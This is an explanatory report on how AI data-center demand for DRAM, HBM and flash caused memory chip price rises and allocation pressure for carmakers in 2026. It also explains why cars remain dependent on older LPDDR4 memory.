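# Automakers and the memory chip shortage of 2026

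## Memory chips in cars and the warnings of early 2026

Cars use the same basic kinds of memory chips as phones and computers. The chips hold the picture on a dashboard display, the camera images that an emergency braking system examines, and the software that runs both. During 2026 they became much more expensive and harder to get because the few companies that make them were devoting more of their output to artificial intelligence (AI) data centers.

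Industry analysts began to warn carmakers about a memory chip shortage in the autumn of 2025. By February 2026, the general motoring press was warning that car factories might stop for lack of chips, as they had in the pandemic-era shortage that cut production in 2021 and 2022 (from here on, the 2021 shortage). Memory prices had risen sharply, memory makers were serving data centers first, and General Motors and Ford had told investors to expect higher costs. But nobody yet knew whether carmakers would run short of memory chips or only pay more for them.

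### What memory does in a car

Cars use two families of memory, DRAM and flash. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a processor's working memory. It is very fast but loses its contents when the power goes off. Flash memory is slower but keeps its contents without power, and cars use two types of it. NAND flash stores data in bulk, and suppliers often buy it in a packaged form called UFS. NOR flash has a much smaller capacity and holds the code that a computer runs first when it starts.

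When the driver of a car with a large center screen and a digital instrument display presses the start button, the cockpit system (the computer behind the displays, navigation and entertainment) reads its start-up code, typically from NOR flash. That code loads the operating system from NAND flash into DRAM, which the main processor then uses as its working memory. The processor composes every frame for both screens there, many times a second, so a sharper or additional screen needs more DRAM. The map and the driver's settings stay in NAND flash, and the processor fetches the part of the map around the car as the car moves.

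The camera sends images to a second computer, which runs driver assistance: systems that warn the driver, brake or steer, up to automated driving. The computer writes each image to DRAM and compares it with earlier ones to judge, for example, whether the car ahead is slowing down. During a software update, the car downloads the new version over the mobile network and stores it in spare NAND flash while the old version keeps running. At a later start, it loads the new version into DRAM.

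Engineers noticed years ago that cars' need for memory was growing. Jung, Huonker and colleagues (2020), of the Fraunhofer research institute IESE, Mercedes-Benz and the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, described car computers as a mixture of graphics processors, general processors and dedicated accelerators, and singled out DRAM and flash among the components. In 2023 Micron, an American memory maker, estimated that the average car held 90 gigabytes of memory and that the amount would roughly triple by 2026 (Ismail, 2026, *The Next Car Chip Shortage Is Coming. Blame AI*). These figures presumably include flash storage as well as DRAM.

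DRAM comes in generations, and a main processor works only with those it was designed for. DDR4 is the fourth generation of the standard type for computers. LPDDR4 is its low-power version and is still common in cars, though new car designs are moving to the next low-power generation, LPDDR5. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips, often eight or twelve high, that sits next to an AI processor in a data center. Cars do not use HBM, but it affects them because memory makers produce both HBM and car memory from the same limited supply of silicon wafers, the discs on which chips are made.

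### From the memory maker to the car factory

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron supply 88 percent of the DRAM that goes into cars, according to Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S, analysts at S&P Global Mobility, the automotive research arm of S&P Global. The three companies sell mostly to carmakers' direct suppliers, known as Tier 1 suppliers, rather than to carmakers. These suppliers, which include Bosch, Visteon and Aumovio, mount the memory next to the main processor on a circuit board, test the finished electronic unit and ship it to the car factory.

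A price rise therefore tends to reach the direct supplier first, and the supplier and carmaker then have to agree on who pays. The Swiss bank UBS expected carmakers to cover about 80 percent of the extra cost, Noble reported in the Detroit News in late February 2026 (*A new microchip shortage is looming. Automakers are racing to prepare*). A shortage also reaches the carmaker through its suppliers. The carmaker may have every other part of the car in stock but lack a cockpit system because its supplier is waiting for one chip.

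Cars accounted for a low single-digit share of the world's DRAM revenue, according to UBS figures that Noble also reported. Phones and tablets brought in about 35 percent, computers 25 percent and data centers 20 percent. When orders exceed output, the memory maker decides how much each customer gets, which the trade calls allocation. Carmakers have little bargaining power because they bring in only a few percent of revenue, at lower margins than data centers. But they also need very little memory. UBS put the DRAM in a car at roughly $25 to $150, a small fraction of the vehicle's price, so a carmaker that cannot ship without the part has good reason to pay double for it.

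Some cars depend on memory chips more than others. Phil Amsrud, an S&P Global analyst, told Noble that Tesla, Rivian and some Chinese manufacturers, which concentrate many functions in a few powerful computers, could not build cars without DRAM. A traditional carmaker, he said, could leave out some features if necessary. Amsrud called it "one of the few times in my recent memory" that being a traditional carmaker might be an advantage.

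### Where the February reports came from

Jalopnik's *AI Data Center Demand May Cause A New Chip Shortage* is a fair example of what car buyers were reading in the middle of that month. The American car site based its case on five main pieces of evidence, three of which were not directly about cars.

One of them concerned hard drives, which store data magnetically on spinning disks, not memory chips. *WD and Seagate confirm*, from the German technology news site Heise Online, reported that Western Digital and Seagate had sold all or nearly all of the hard drives they would make in 2026, largely to operators of AI data centers. It also described data-center operators buying solid-state drives, which contain NAND flash, as a substitute. Nolte's commentary for the same site, *The hyperscalers always win*, likewise blamed the run on hard drives for the next shortage, in solid-state drives. Pressure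 on NAND flash could in time reach the chips that store a car's maps, but *WD and Seagate confirm* does not mention cars. Jalopnik made that connection itself.

Jalopnik's figure of a 90 percent rise in memory prices between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 comes from Counterpoint Research's *Memory Prices Surge Up to 90% From Q4 2025* (2026), released on February 5. The market research firm gave a range of 80 to 90 percent for the quarter so far and named DRAM for ordinary servers as the main cause. The contract price of one 64-gigabyte server module (the price agreed for a period with a regular buyer) had risen from $450 to over $900. Prices for automotive memory had risen more slowly. In May, S&P Global (2026) put the January price of automotive LPDDR4 about 70 percent above its level a year earlier. Counterpoint also reported, though Jalopnik did not, that LPDDR4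 was in short supply and that phone makers were shifting their orders to LPDDR5. Carmakers take far longer to make that change.

The price figures deserve to be taken seriously even though they came from servers. Counterpoint's forecast only two months earlier had been much too low. The firm had expected memory prices to rise by 30 percent through the fourth quarter and perhaps another 20 percent in early 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *The AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis* (2025).

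Micron's withdrawal from consumer memory was the third piece of evidence from outside the car industry. On December 3, 2025, Micron (2025) announced that it would give up Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory to the public for 29 years, and would stop shipping to shops and distributors at the end of February. It said that AI data centers had caused a surge in demand and that it wanted to improve supply for "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments." The decision covered products for home computers, not automotive chips, but it showed that a leading memory maker, one of the three on which cars depend, was prepared to drop a whole class of customer. Kelt Reeves, who runs the American computer builder Falcon Northwest, told Bloomberg that the end of Crucial set off a "stampede" for stock, which drove prices to new highs in January.

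*Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis* (Mochizuki, 2026), the same Bloomberg story, is also the source of the remark that did most to link the shortage to cars. "We are already seeing signs of panic buying within the auto sector," said MS Hwang, an analyst at Counterpoint. Two of Jalopnik's five items therefore trace back to one research firm. Hwang did not name any buyers or give quantities. The claim was still plausible, because in December Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S had described panic among carmakers and their direct suppliers, with buyers buying up the available stock. Panic buying is itself a danger, because companies that order more than they need for fear of missing out can create a shortage that the underlying demand would not have caused.

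Only the last item came from a carmaker. On February 11 an analyst at Wolfe Research asked Sherry House, Ford's chief financial officer, whether the DRAM shortage was a large issue. House's answer takes up about one sentence in Ford's transcript, *Wolfe Research Global Auto, Auto Tech And Semiconductor Conference* (2026). She said Ford was managing the matter, believed "at this point in time" that it had access to sufficient supply, and had included the pressure on prices in its plans. The conversation then turned to warranty costs. Ismail's article for The Drive appeared within days and relied on the same answer, the same remark about panic buying and the same Micron announcement, so readers of both pieces saw the same facts twice.

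Jalopnik ended its argument by citing Elon Musk, who had said that Tesla would have to build its own chip factory. Musk was talking about a constraint "in three or four years" that involved processors as well as memory.

### Had any factory stopped?

The February articles reported warnings and price rises, but none named a factory that had stopped for lack of memory. Noble's report shows companies reassuring their investors. Mary Barra, the chief executive of General Motors, said on an earnings call that the company saw no issues "that are going to impact our ability to produce." Stellantis, the maker of Chrysler and Jeep, said it was monitoring the situation. Sachin Lawande, the chief executive of Visteon, expected the company to largely meet its customers' demand for the year, with some "timing impacts" to manage. Executives have a motive to sound calm on such calls, but they also face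 trouble with shareholders if they hide a stoppage they expect.

The Chinese companies were gloomier. Gasgoo's *Is the Auto Chip Shortage Coming Again?* (2026) collected several of their statements from January. Lei Jun, the chairman of Xiaomi, said that memory was adding thousands of yuan to the cost of each new SU7 sedan. William Li, the founder of Nio, called memory the industry's heaviest cost burden of the year and advised customers to buy soon, which was also in Nio's interest. The most alarming figure in circulation was a prediction by a supply-chain executive at Li Auto, who warned that deliveries of automotive memory could fall below half of what buyers needed in 2026.

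The coverage included one actual stoppage, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of the memory shortage. Insurance Journal (2026), in a Bloomberg report on the threat from data centers, mentioned that Honda and other manufacturers had recently idled production because of a disruption at Nexperia, a chipmaker that a Dutch court had removed from its Chinese owner's control.

### Two forecasts

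S&P Global Mobility had been following the problem longest. In October 2025, it expected tighter allocation, longer waits and higher prices, but no immediate shortage (S&P Global, 2025). Its later announcement for a November 26 webinar, *Navigating the upcoming automotive DRAM chip shortage* (2025), described a potentially more disruptive event than the Nexperia crisis, with effects on the industry from the first quarter of 2026.

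In their full forecast in December, Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S argued that supply would be tight in 2026 and 2027, but that carmakers could get chips by matching what other industries would pay for the same wafers. Memory makers were retiring DDR4 and LPDDR4 for consumer products but would keep making them for cars until the end of 2027, by S&P's estimate. The analysts expected prices in new contracts to rise by 70 to 100 percent in 2026, with carmakers absorbing the cost and no loss of world production of cars and light trucks. They allowed for isolated, or "anecdotal", disruption, caused mostly by panic buying. From 2028, they predicted, the older chips would quickly become unobtainable at any price.

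S&P's analysts differed on how severe the disruption would be. Matthew Beecham, a colleague at S&P Global Mobility, started from the same 70 to 100 percent but gave a stronger warning. Fung's *The next thing that could hurt global vehicle production*, written for Australian readers, quotes him as foreseeing "panic buying and production disruptions across the industry." In February, however, S&P Global (2026) returned to the milder view and advised car dealers to tell customers that the shortage was a matter of allocation and cost, "not a production stoppage." It qualified this by saying that the shortage was more about cost and the mix of features "at least initially."

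In a January 2026 report, UBS analysts led by David Lesne warned that disruption could begin in the second quarter. They found that some companies were already acknowledging price increases of more than 100 percent, and Lesne "would not rule out some material downside risk" to world vehicle production. Insurance Journal reported that UBS considered Visteon and Aumovio the most exposed direct suppliers, and Tesla and Rivian the most exposed carmakers, ahead of Ford and General Motors. Lesne later told Noble that supply might be even tighter in 12 to 24 months because memory makers earn less from the basic chips that cars use.

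*DRAM Shortage Risk Emerges for Automakers as AI Pulls Supply* (2026), a summary by the distributor IBS Electronics, distinguished two kinds of disruption. In a cost shock, suppliers and carmakers fight over who pays the higher prices, but the industry can still build as many cars. In an allocation shock, the chips exist but arrive late or in too few numbers, and one missing part holds up a shipment. IBS sells chips and has some interest in customers being nervous, but the distinction is useful.

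The two forecasts differ less than the headlines suggested. Both assumed that prices would roughly double, and both allowed for some halted production. They differ over scale, and S&P's December forecast is easier to prove wrong. UBS's statement that it could not rule out disruption would be true even if none occurred, so the parts of its warning worth checking are the date and the list of names. S&P's forecast would be wrong if a lack of memory visibly reduced world car production in 2026 or 2027, or if a carmaker offered the going price for older chips and still could not get them.

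## How AI data centers take memory capacity from other buyers

S&P's milder forecast assumed that a carmaker could get memory by matching what other industries would pay for the same wafers. That price depends on how memory makers divide their wafers. AI data centers have changed the division by buying HBM, which uses far more silicon than ordinary DRAM, and by buying very large amounts of ordinary DRAM and flash memory.

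### HBM and wafer area

An AI processor can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary DRAM can supply it with data. HBM narrows the gap with thousands of short connections to the processor, and each generation of processors carries more of it. In 2026 the HBM on a custom AI chip, such as Google's, is rising from 96 or 192 gigabytes to 216 or 288, according to *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce. The firm expected Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to carry 384 gigabytes per processor in 2027. That is more than four times Micron's estimate of the memory, including flash, in the average car in 2023.

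A gigabyte of HBM also needs more wafer area than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Part of each chip's area goes to the vertical connections that run through the stack, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), Sanjay Mehrotra, the chief executive, put the "trade ratio" between HBM and DDR5 at 3 to 1, meaning that the wafer area that yields one gigabyte of HBM would yield three gigabytes of DDR5. He said the ratio increases with future generations of HBM. S&P Global reported that by June 2026 Micron's head of operations, Bhatia, was putting the ratio above 3 to 1.

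Suppose a factory makes 300 units of ordinary DRAM from 100 wafers, or three units per wafer. The maker then switches ten of those wafers to HBM. Output of ordinary DRAM falls by 10 percent, to 270 units, while the ten wafers yield only ten units of HBM. The factory still processes 100 wafers, but it now makes 280 units of memory in total instead of 300.

TrendForce estimated that HBM took about 18 percent of all DRAM wafers at the end of 2025, and expected it to take 22 percent at the end of 2026 and 30 percent at the end of 2027. HBM's share of the industry's DRAM output, measured in bits, is about 8, 9 and 13 percent at those dates. These figures imply that HBM uses roughly 2.5 to 2.9 times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, which is close to Micron's ratio. The share of wafers left for other DRAM falls from 82 percent to 78 percent and then to 70 percent. Unless the makers process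 more wafers in total, the 2027 drop leaves about a tenth fewer wafers for other DRAM, as in the example.

The drop in 2026 was only half as large and cannot by itself explain the year's prices. Micron expected the industry to ship about 20 percent more DRAM in 2026 than in 2025. If HBM's share of those bits rose by one percentage point, output of ordinary DRAM must also have grown, by nearly a fifth on a rough estimate. Phone, computer and car makers still ran short because data centers also bought much of the ordinary DRAM.

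### What else servers buy

An AI server contains both AI processors and general-purpose processors (CPUs), which prepare data, schedule the work and need their own ordinary DRAM. Servers used to have about one CPU for every eight AI processors. TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) describes a move toward one for every four, and one for every two in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. The firm attributed the change to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. An agent runs the model repeatedly, and keeping the intermediate results in memory takes less computation than recalculating them each time.

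By the autumn, cloud companies were also buying more ordinary memory modules for general servers that run AI agents, because they could finally get enough CPUs for those servers. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported this in its coverage of TrendForce's October forecasts.

Low-power DRAM matters more directly to carmakers because cars use the same family of chips. Micron sells server modules made of low-power DRAM that use a third of the power of standard ones. Carmakers that move from LPDDR4 to LPDDR5 in new cars are therefore adopting a product that data centers also want. In August TrendForce (2026) reported that even Nvidia had halved the low-power memory on its next Vera Rubin modules, after deciding that LPDDR5X, a faster version of LPDDR5, would probably remain scarce through 2027. Nvidia was also considering a lower specification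 of HBM for Rubin Ultra, partly because the general DRAM shortage would limit the wafers available for HBM.

Flash memory is under similar pressure. TrendForce expected demand for data-center solid-state drives, measured in bits, to grow by more than 80 percent in 2026, and buyers had already reserved most of the additional supply. Mehrotra told investors on Micron's June call that some makers have also converted cleanroom space from NAND flash to DRAM, which slows the growth of flash output. In its July outlook, TrendForce expected flash supply to grow much faster in 2027, so buyers of UFS may have an easier year than buyers of DRAM.

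Cloud companies have kept buying memory as prices have risen. In *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), TrendForce estimates that DRAM and NAND flash will account for 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. It also expects their total capital spending to grow by half in 2027, so their spending on memory would more than double, partly because of higher prices.

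### The lowest price a memory maker will accept

Manufacturers make chips in cleanrooms, dust-free halls that hold a limited number of machines, which can process only so many wafers a month. New factories take years to build, so until they open, a manufacturer that wants to make more of one product must make less of another. It has good reason to use each wafer for the product that earns the most.

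The lowest price per gigabyte that a maker should accept for car memory is therefore what the wafer would earn in its best other use, divided by the gigabytes of car memory it yields.

In an invented example, a chipmaker can earn $20,000 from a wafer by making server memory, or use it to make 4,000 gigabytes of car memory. To earn as much from the car memory, it must charge at least $5 per gigabyte. If server prices rise so that the same wafer would bring in $36,000, the minimum becomes $9. The minimum price of car memory has risen 80 percent, although the chip, the cost of making it and the number of cars are unchanged. If a tenth of the memory also fails the stricter tests for cars, the wafer yields only 3,600 gigabytes and the minimum rises to $10.

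This rule explains why the AI boom raises the prices carmakers pay for memory, but actual prices can differ from the minimum it sets. Packaging and testing costs vary between products, existing contracts hold some prices down, and a memory maker may accept less from a customer it expects to need after the boom.

During 2026, car customers were bidding mainly against buyers of ordinary server memory. TrendForce calculated that, from the first quarter, a wafer of DDR5 made into ordinary 64-gigabyte server modules brought in more revenue and profit than a wafer of HBM. The three large makers set HBM prices once a year, while ordinary DRAM prices rose every quarter. Many accounts, including that of Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S, say HBM draws wafers away from cars because it is more profitable, which was reasonable in December 2025 but soon went out of date.

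The published prices roughly support this. Counterpoint's price of over $900 for a 64-gigabyte module in early 2026 comes to about $14 per gigabyte. At a ratio of 3 to 1, HBM must sell for about $42 per gigabyte to bring in as much per wafer. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce forecast a 2027 price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, the current generation, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. Only the top of that range would match the server module's revenue per wafer. The comparison ignores the cost of stacking HBM and of assembling modules.

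HBM is now catching up with ordinary DRAM in profitability. 박 (2026) reported in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*, for the South Korean news site iNews24, that Micron had signed contracts for most of its 2027 HBM at sharply higher prices and expected the gap to shrink. TrendForce expected makers to move wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM depending on how such negotiations turned out. Which product earns more makes little difference to carmakers, because the minimum price for car memory follows the more profitable of the two.

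### Did carmakers pay more, or receive less?

We can check the rule against Micron's accounts, because the company reports its automotive and embedded business separately. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product. In the quarter that ended in November 2025, it was 45 percent for the automotive and embedded unit and 66 percent for the cloud memory unit, as one would expect if carmakers were the less profitable customers. Micron's results show that the automotive and embedded margin then rose to 68 percent, and to 79 percent in the quarter to May, compared with 26 percent a year earlier. In the quarter to September 3, it reached 84 percent, while the cloud memory margin was 83 percent, according to *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026) from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

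The gap with cloud memory therefore closed in nine months. If the unit's costs and product mix had stayed the same, a rise in margin from 45 to 84 percent would mean that its prices had more than tripled. The unit also sells to factories and other industrial customers, so these margins don't reflect car memory alone. Two other Micron units, which sell to phone and computer makers and to the rest of the data-center market, had margins of 90 percent, so Micron may still have earned more from a wafer by using it for those customers than for carmakers. Even so, the convergence fits S&P's forecast.

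Memory makers ship less to buyers who do not pay what the wafer would earn elsewhere. In the November quarter, Micron shipped more memory to automotive and embedded customers and less to phone and computer makers. The same thing happened in a later quarter, when the phone and computer business was the only Micron unit to ship less, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. At Micron, at least, data centers took their extra memory from phone and computer makers, while automotive and industrial customers kept their volume and paid more for it.

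*AI demand-driven memory crunch leaves smart cars exposed* (Huang, 2026), however, lists cars with advanced electronics among the hardest-hit products and reports sharper shortages at Chinese carmakers. Micron calls itself the market leader in automotive memory, so its customers may have fared better than those of other memory makers.

### Why carmakers have little leverage

Carmakers have little leverage in threatening to stop buying memory, because they account for only a low single-digit percentage of DRAM revenue. If they all stopped, memory makers would have to find other customers for a few percent of their output, and data centers already want more than they can get.

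Carmakers also have few other suppliers to choose from. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply 88 percent of automotive DRAM and produce over 90 percent of all DRAM, according to CBT News' *AI boom may trigger the next auto chip shortage*. A carmaker that turns down Samsung's price has to ask SK Hynix or Micron, which have the same alternative uses for their wafers, so the three companies' offers can be close even if they haven't agreed on a price.

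Even very large buyers have felt this. Wu Yongqiao runs the intelligent driving and control division in China for Bosch, one of the biggest suppliers to the car industry. At a conference in November, Wu said that the main suppliers of automotive memory charge the same prices worldwide and "this means no one can negotiate," according to Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits* (2026). The article lists those suppliers as Samsung, Micron and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese maker, so a local alternative had not helped Bosch's Chinese business avoid the price.

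Data centers' share of DRAM revenue has probably grown since UBS estimated it at about 20 percent. Micron's two data-center units brought in 63 percent of the company's revenue in the quarter that ended September 3. That figure includes flash memory and covers only one company, but the gap is too large to be explained by differences in definition alone.

Carmakers matter slightly more to Micron than the worldwide share suggests. Its automotive and embedded unit earned $6.8 billion in the same quarter, about 13 percent of the total. Micron has also signed multi-year agreements with several smaller car-industry customers, and presented the agreements to investors as a sign of its commitment to the sector.

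### The division of 2027's output

Memory makers allocated much of the coming year's supply in the summer. In July Jaejune Kim, an executive vice president in Samsung's memory business, told investors that the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026. Chen (2026) also reported in *Samsung* that the company was moving 60 to 70 percent of its capacity into binding multiyear contracts. Buyers without one would have to share the rest.

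A few days later, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported that the makers had already finished much of their negotiation over 2027. *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份* (鲍), published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had allocated all of their DRAM and HBM for 2027, to small buyers as well as large ones, and that many customers had paid deposits to secure their share. Some companies did not know that July and August were the decisive months. One industry source said that those that did know kept quiet because more applicants would have meant less memory for each. Chen Libai, chairman of the memory-module maker Adata, expected HBM and AI servers to take about 70 percent of DRAM capacity.

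TrendForce similarly says that the three makers have largely allocated their 2027 capacity for DRAM and HBM, Yicai Global reported on November 16. According to TrendForce, cloud and AI companies have secured most of that capacity through long-term contracts, and other customers will get only 60 to 70 percent of what they requested. A direct supplier that requested exactly the memory it needs for 100,000 cockpit systems would get enough for 60,000 to 70,000 and would have to cover the rest from stock or the open market.

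The shortfall may be smaller than it sounds. Buyers who expect a cut have reason to ask for more than they need, and computer makers were already buying aggressively in October to prepare for 2027. The proportion is also not clearly worse than in 2026. In January TrendForce relayed a report that most phone and computer brands could secure only 50 to 70 percent of their planned supply for that year. Bao (鲍) had also given the estimate of 60 to 70 percent in August, as the industry's view of what buyers usually receive, so the TrendForce figure may not be independent confirmation. Neither version includes a separate number for cars. Yicai Global reports only that makers are not giving automotive chips priority.

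A more alarming estimate came in late October, when industry sources expected the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters, according to Han (2026) in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*. The figure more plausibly describes the supply left for buyers outside the long-term contracts than total output, which seems unlikely to fall that far while the factories are running and demand is so strong. Those buyers could include direct suppliers that arrange their purchases year by year.

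### DRAM prices through 2026

Prices kept rising all year, but more slowly toward the end. The table shows the quarter-on-quarter change in contract prices for ordinary DRAM. The middle column gives TrendForce's own estimates and forecasts, and the right-hand column gives figures that TrendForce drew from several press reports in October, as relayed by the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026).

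| Quarter | TrendForce | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | 55–60% (January forecast) | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | – | about 80% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 13–18% | about 40% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% (forecast) | about 20% |
| First quarter of 2027 | 5–10% (forecast) | – |
| Second quarter of 2027 | 3–8% (forecast) | – |
| Third quarter of 2027 | 0–5% (forecast) | – |
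| Fourth quarter of 2027 | 0–5% (forecast) | – |

The two columns differ widely for the second half of 2026. TrendForce's own figures add up to a rise of 24 to 36 percent over the two quarters, while the press reports add up to 68 percent. The two sets of figures may cover different products or customers. Some large buyers have long-term agreements that keep their increases below the market average, while buyers without one pay the market price.

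In May, TrendForce forecast that DRAM revenue would reach $618.7 billion in 2026, about four times the 2025 figure. If the industry shipped only a fifth more memory, as Micron expected, that revenue would mean the average price per gigabyte had more than tripled.

In the most recent forecasts, presented in Seoul on November 18, TrendForce predicted that prices would rise more slowly throughout 2027. Compounded, the increases come to a further 8 to 31 percent over the year. Counterpoint was a little more optimistic and expected prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027. Neither firm forecast a return to 2025 prices.

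### Is AI alone to blame?

Memory makers have repeatedly gone through the same cycle: high prices lead to too much investment, the extra supply brings prices down, and makers cut back until the next shortage (Fortune, 2026). The last bust came in 2023. According to S&P Global, after that year's heavy losses and overcapacity, makers were cautious about investing again just as data-center demand took off. Because a factory takes years to build, their caution in 2023 and 2024 meant fewer wafers in 2026.

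The research firm IDC (2026) names AI demand as the main cause of the shortage but adds that the large producers made it worse through deliberate "supply discipline," putting profitability and their most advanced products ahead of volume. Micron's language fits that description. In December 2025, Mehrotra said the company could not meet demand in any part of its market, and in the same remarks he promised it would remain "disciplined" in its capital spending.

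But caution would not have caused this shortage without AI. The industry had too much capacity in 2023, and demand for phones and computers was weak in 2026, though partly because of high memory prices. Those markets would not have made DRAM prices triple.

It is harder to say how much bolder investment would have helped, because makers would have had to build for demand they did not foresee. In December 2025 Micron moved its forecast of when annual HBM sales would reach $100 billion from 2030 to 2028. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S also wrote that makers had failed to foresee the surge. They added that investment in new capacity had grown strongly since 2023, which suggests that makers' caution did not last long.

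Micron's explanation puts less of the responsibility on memory makers. Each new manufacturing process now adds less memory per wafer than earlier ones did, so the industry needs more wafers and more cleanrooms to grow at the same rate. Construction is slow, and skilled workers, permits and electricity are hard to get. These limits are real and would have slowed even a company eager to invest, though Micron, with a gross margin of 87 percent, has an obvious interest in describing the shortage as unavoidable.

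Micron's capital expenditure rose from $4.5 billion in the quarter to November 2025 to an estimated figure of almost $11 billion in the quarter to September 3, 2026. The estimate is the difference between its operating cash flow and its free cash flow. Revenue grew faster, so the share spent on new capacity fell from about a third to a fifth.

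## Why cars depend on older memory and what happens when its production ends

Memory makers are concentrating future investment on LPDDR5 and its successor, LPDDR6, according to S&P Global. But the computers in many cars now in production work only with DDR4 or LPDDR4, and most makers of those chips are phasing them out. Phone makers can choose new memory for each year's models, while carmakers choose the memory for a dashboard years before they sell the first car and then build that car for several more years.

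### One cockpit system from 2020 to 2040

The choice of a car's main processor also determines which memory it can use. Every main processor contains a memory controller, a circuit that sends commands to the DRAM and times the arrival of each bit. The controller works only with the generations of DRAM it was built for, and no software update can add another. Nvidia's Xavier processor for driver assistance, for example, uses LPDDR4X, a lower-power version of LPDDR4, while its successor Orin uses LPDDR5. Consider a hypothetical cockpit system with dates plausible for a traditional carmaker. The carmaker and its direct supplier chose the main processor in 2020 for a model that would go on sale in 2023. LPDDR5 was then only just appearing in expensive phones, so the carmaker picked a processor that used LPDDR4.

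The supplier designed the circuit board in 2021, tested the finished unit in 2022 and began deliveries in 2023, for 100,000 cars a year. A facelift in 2027 will bring new bumpers and screen graphics but keep the same computer, because changing it would mean repeating the tests. The last car will leave the factory at the end of 2030, but carmakers commonly require suppliers to provide spare parts for ten to fifteen years after that. The supplier may therefore need LPDDR4 until 2040 or later, at least 26 years after JEDEC, the industry body that writes memory standards, published its standard.

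Chip companies were still making long-term plans for LPDDR4 a decade after that. In August 2024 Samsung was supplying LPDDR4X for Qualcomm's premium car platforms and planned to supply carmakers and parts makers over the long term, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics and Qualcomm Collaborate on Automotive Semiconductors for the First Time*. A carmaker that chose such a platform then might not start production until 2027.

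### Testing and approval

Heat is one reason carmakers do not simply buy phone memory. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every bit many times a second. The charge leaks faster when the chip is hot, and a computer behind a dashboard in the sun can get much hotter than a phone in a pocket. The car's computer also has to start in severe cold and keep working for the life of the car.

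Chip makers usually test car chips to AEC-Q100, a standard from the Automotive Electronics Council, which the big American carmakers founded in the 1990s. The chip maker first chooses a temperature grade, such as Grade 2, which runs from minus 40 to 105 degrees Celsius. In one of the main tests, it runs 77 chips from each of three production lots at the grade's top temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and none may fail. In other tests, it moves chips repeatedly between extreme cold and heat, exposes them to damp air and applies static discharges.

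Testing a sample of 231 chips cannot prove that a chip is reliable enough for a car. If one chip in a hundred were bad enough to fail the six-week test, all 231 would still pass about one time in ten (0.99 to the power of 231 is roughly 0.10). A pass therefore shows with 90 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of the chips would fail, but carmakers count acceptable failures in parts per million. Carmakers also rely on the chipmaker's screening of every chip it ships and on how its earlier chips have performed in cars, a record that a new entrant doesn't have.

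Chip makers run the AEC-Q100 tests themselves and give the results to their customers, who decide whether to accept them. No authority issues certificates. If a chip maker later changes its manufacturing process or moves production to another factory, it has to repeat many of the tests and notify its customers. The standard also keeps out some possible suppliers. S&P Global Mobility (2026) noted in February that the Chinese maker CXMT did not yet offer DRAM qualified to AEC-Q100.

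Memory used for driver assistance must meet further requirements because an error could affect the brakes or steering. The international standard ISO 26262 covers how systems detect and handle such faults. SK Hynix's automotive LPDDR5X received ASIL-D, the standard's highest grade, in January 2026. The German testing company TÜV SÜD assessed the development process, design, verification and quality management, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SK hynix LPDDR5X achieves ASIL-D*.

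The direct supplier still has to test the complete unit, since a good chip can fail on a poorly designed board. It shakes the unit, heats and cools it, and checks for radio interference. It then asks the carmaker to approve the unit, often through the production part approval process (PPAP), which requires drawings, test results and samples from the actual production line. Once the unit is approved, the supplier cannot change the memory chip without the carmaker's consent. Even a simple memory swap takes months of retesting, according to The Investor's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron race to dominate automotive memory*.

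### Why LPDDR5 does not fit an LPDDR4 board

A supplier that loses its source of LPDDR4 can look for the same kind of chip from another maker. JEDEC's standards fix the connections and the electrical behavior, so a Micron chip can usually go on a board designed for a Samsung chip of the same type and capacity. The supplier adjusts the memory settings, repeats some of the tests and asks for approval. Memory chips from different generations are not easily interchangeable. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S write that this is true of memory chips across vehicle systems, unlike analog chips and microcontrollers, but that seems too pessimistic for two chips that follow the same standard.

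A board designed for LPDDR4 cannot use LPDDR5. The common automotive package for LPDDR4 has 200 solder balls on its underside, while the one for LPDDR5 has 315 in a different pattern, so the newer chip does not fit. LPDDR4's data signals run at 1.1 volts (0.6 volts in LPDDR4X), and LPDDR5's run at 0.5 volts. LPDDR5 also needs an extra fast clock signal for its data, which an LPDDR4 board has no connection for.

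A new circuit board is not enough to move from LPDDR4 to LPDDR5 if the processor's memory controller was built only for LPDDR4, because the controller sends commands in a format that an LPDDR5 chip cannot interpret. LPDDR5 is also faster, carrying up to 6,400 million bits a second on each data connection, compared with 4,266 million for LPDDR4X. At the higher rate, small differences in the length or shape of the board's copper tracks can corrupt the data.

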